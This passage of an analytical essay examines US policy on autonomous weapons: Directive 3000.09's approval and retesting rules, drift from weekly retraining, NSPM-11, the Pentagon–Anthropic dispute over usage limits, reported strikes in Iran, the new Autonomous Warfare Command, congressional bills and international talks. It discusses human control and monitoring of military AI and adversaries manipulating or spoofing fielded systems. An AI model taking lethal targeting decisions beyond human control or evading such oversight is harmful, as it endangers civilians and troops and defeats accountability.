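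The directive's other requirements are more concrete. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Its display must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch functions off. The services must certify that operators have completed training, and testers must try the weapon against opponents who adapt. The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so developers must account for enemy deception.

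The directive does not require a person in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it explains how to get one approved. In June 2026 a Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe what US forces have done so far.

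Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check the design, the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need.

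Many systems never reach these officials. Applied to examples from earlier sections, the rules work out roughly like this:

| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Unarmed drones that watch a river crossing and report targets | No; the directive does not cover unarmed platforms |
| A language-model agent that attacks computer networks | No; the directive does not cover cyber capabilities |
| A loitering munition that strikes only the target its operator selected | No; ordinary approval is enough |
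| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | No, as long as an operator supervises it |
| A drone sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model | Yes, twice |

The first row is the most troubling because the river drones could send the artillery a false target, yet the directive would not have required anyone to review them, since they carry no weapon. CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Patriot row covers the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Such systems must still pass tests, but the three officials do not have to look at the results.

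Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is or whether it has stopped any bad weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that little had changed three years later.

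### When retraining changes the weapon

The directive's section on testing applies to any change made after the first operational tests, though it does not mention machine learning by name. Testers must confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. They must also look for new "operating states" and test how the weapon behaves in each. If the change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again.

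This suits software with a short list of modes, such as search, track and attack. Retraining a learned policy can change what the weapon does in every mode without changing the list, so a tester who looked only for new modes would miss the change. The general duty to test still applies, but the director of operational testing decides much of how it works in practice. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

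A changed weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive gives no number for this. Suppose an army retrains a policy every week, and each version makes the same decision as the previous one in 99% of test cases. If the changes are independent and never cancel out, the version in use after a year agrees with the approved one in only

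0.99⁵² ≈ 59%

of cases, although no single update looked substantial. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one that officials approved, as well as with last week's.

The directive also requires evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data. That is sensible when the enemy keeps changing its methods, but every change requires more testing. The directive doesn't outright forbid a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, but it would be very hard to make such a weapon comply, because its algorithms would change before anybody could test the changes.

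### The turn to speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants an "AI-first" force, ranked slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect alignment in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026. The strategy also announced the simulation project Ender's Foundry. On the same day, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads this as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

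On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a 90-day deadline and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest version available outside the department.

The memorandum is less one-sided than its critics suggest. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range, but does not specify how much evidence of controllability is enough.

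Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to study the risks. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. He also pointed out that an adversary could manipulate a system the Pentagon had rushed into the field, causing an accident so that an allied government would withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace. This last objection is more serious than a general appeal for caution, because opponents have repeatedly found weaknesses that ordinary testing missed.

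Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the current directive can accommodate new technology and that the military will want weapons it can rely on. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, expects any policy to be out of date within six months. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure.

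### Anthropic and the right to refuse

The "any lawful use" policy soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company was reportedly willing to adapt its rules for military customers but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

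The Pentagon argues that the military should decide how it uses a model. Its official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. Voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president, and a unit in combat cannot negotiate over a supplier's terms of service. But a limit that both sides accept in a contract is different from a supplier switching off a model during a battle. The supplier may also know more than its customer about how the model fails, as Anthropic does from its 2026 test incidents.

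After Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. The dispute was still going on in June, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

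By then NSPM-11 had extended the argument to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web points out that a company with safety concerns about a deployed model could not withdraw it.

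One clear benefit of the memorandum's rule for oversight is that it forbids suppliers from silently updating their models, which can make earlier test results worthless. But the same rule could delay an urgent repair, and it prevents the supplier, one of the few outside parties able to stop a misused model, from doing so. A better arrangement would let the supplier report a dangerous fault to someone with authority to suspend the system, such as the director of operational testing.

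### What the wars in Iran and Ukraine establish

Both sides of this argument cite the US war with Iran, which began in late February 2026. NOTUS states that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It also reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

These reports do not establish that an AI model selected the school, or that anyone would have noticed the error if no model had been used. If the database was out of date, a person working from it by hand could have made the same mistake. An officer who approved the strike after looking at the same database would have had no independent check, much like the Patriot crews of 2003. The attacks were also not necessarily carried out by autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known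 to use Claude or any other leading model inside such a weapon.

The reported pace of a thousand attacks a day, or one every 86 seconds, also doesn't show that people approved targets blindly. If each target took one analyst 30 minutes to check, 21 analysts on duty around the clock could check them all, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The quality of review depended on how many reviewers there were and what they could see, and neither is public. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

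In Ukraine, jamming has clearly pushed both sides towards software that steers drones over the last stretch of their flight. Claims that drones routinely choose their own targets are harder to confirm, because wreckage may not show whether a person or the software chose the target. There is no public count of mistaken strikes with and without AI for either war, so we cannot tell from these wars whether the software makes attacks more accurate.

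### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the US military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

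*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the plans for the command. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine, must make the command initially operational by 1 October 2027. The team was to consult Congress about the command's buying powers by 31 December 2026, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command must be authorised by law. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

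The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, adapt them quickly and win the "cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. The published mission and deadlines contain nothing about human judgement, testing or reporting accidents. This proves little, because one would not expect to find such rules in a one-page schedule. Directive 3000.09 already requires every combatant commander to use autonomous weapons only as their testing and approval allow.

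The 2023 directive makes the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for designing and testing weapons, but it does not mention the new command. Hegseth wants that command to have "service-like authorities", so it might develop weapons as well as direct their use. The rewritten directive should give it the same testing duties as a service. It would also help if the officers who judge the tests did not report to people whose success depends on when the weapons are delivered.

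### What Congress has added

The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, with guidelines for buying future ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. The assessment requirement could cover models that help to select targets, which the weapons directive largely leaves out.

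For 2027 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. Its June draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out part of what human judgement requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee drew mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and used large parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Kelly. Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

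The repository may be the most valuable part, because missing data hampered the investigations of the 2003 shootdowns. The rules on human control are useful but incomplete, because they specify what the machine must make possible but set no standard for the operator. A system that gave its operator a stop button and three seconds per target could satisfy most of them.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which may differ from the June draft on any of these points.

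### Promises between states

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It has no legal force and no inspectors. Under the declaration, states should give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life and keep the ability to switch it off. They may use systems that keep learning or updating, including weapons, but should make sure, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded.

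Talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Well over 100 states want a treaty. Most proposals would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. But the talks work by consensus, so a single state can block the result. The expert group's mandate was to draft elements of an agreement by the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. Even if the group completed that task, states would still have to negotiate the treaty itself, and none exists yet.

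Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons. It has voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on the subject. The United States supported the first resolution but voted against the one in late 2025.

China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defines a weapon as unacceptable only if it has several features together, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost any real weapon has some kind of off switch, so it would fall outside that definition. But because the definition includes uncontrolled learning, China might agree to a narrow ban on that.

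States have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly that people should control the decision itself, which leaves out software that interprets warnings or recommends a response. Russia has made no comparable joint commitment. The Senate draft would likewise forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but Liang notes that it omits the ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

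### Prohibiting weapons that nobody can predict

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Many governments agree. Their best argument is that the law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and commanders cannot weigh these without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit. A weapon that keeps learning during its mission is even harder to predict.

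Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that predictability is a matter of degree. Artillery shells scatter and frightened soldiers make mistakes, yet commanders may lawfully use both. A ban would also be hard to verify, because the difference between a frozen policy and one that keeps learning can be a single software setting that no inspector sees. These are good objections to a ban on everything that involves machine learning, but they are less persuasive against a ban on learning during an attack. Gunners have measured how shells scatter, whereas nobody can measure a policy that is still changing. The Pentagon's retesting rules already come close to excluding weapons that learn during an attack, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they do in their speeches.

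### Permitting weapons that pass the tests

Existing US policy judges a weapon by how it performs and who is responsible for it, and does not ban any particular technology. It therefore allows defences that people could not operate fast enough by hand, such as Patriot under heavy missile attack. A ban on selecting targets without a person could lead to deaths on the ground. Supporters add that commanders have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might hit their own side, which is why Horowitz trusts the military to insist on reliability.

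That trust has failed before, when crew training left out Patriot's known errors. Commanders can reject an unreliable weapon only if somebody tells them it is unreliable, and the people who know may be under pressure to deliver it. The current system also depends on reviews that outsiders cannot examine, a testing office that may lose most of its funding, and an undefined phrase. The policy is defensible if weapons are really tested. Publishing the number of weapons reviewed, rejected and waived each year would show whether they are, and would reveal little to an enemy.

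### Fielding weapons before the enemy does

Hegseth and his colleagues think the present rules suit a slower kind of war. NSPM-11 describes competitors who deploy autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English archers defeated a larger French army in heavy armour, because he expects cheap drones to defeat expensive weapons in the same way. On this view, the deaths of soldiers while a useful drone awaits approval matter as much as deaths in an accident, but no investigation counts them.

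Whether to skip testing so that a weapon arrives sooner depends partly on how long the test takes. Suppose a new drone would save two soldiers' lives for each day it arrives sooner, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 300 people. Fielding it untested would kill 30 people on average. If testing always finds the flaw, the Pentagon's leaders would be right to skip a 30-day test, because 60 soldiers would die during the delay, but wrong to skip a seven-day test, because only 14 would. These figures are invented and leave out the chance that an accident starts a wider conflict, which would justify a longer test.

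Whether delay is the greater danger therefore depends on how quickly an armed force can test. Test ranges, realistic simulators and standard methods would shorten the delay without skipping tests, and NSPM-11 orders some of this work. All of it needs experienced testers, but the administration, which wants weapons fielded sooner, has asked Congress to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds.
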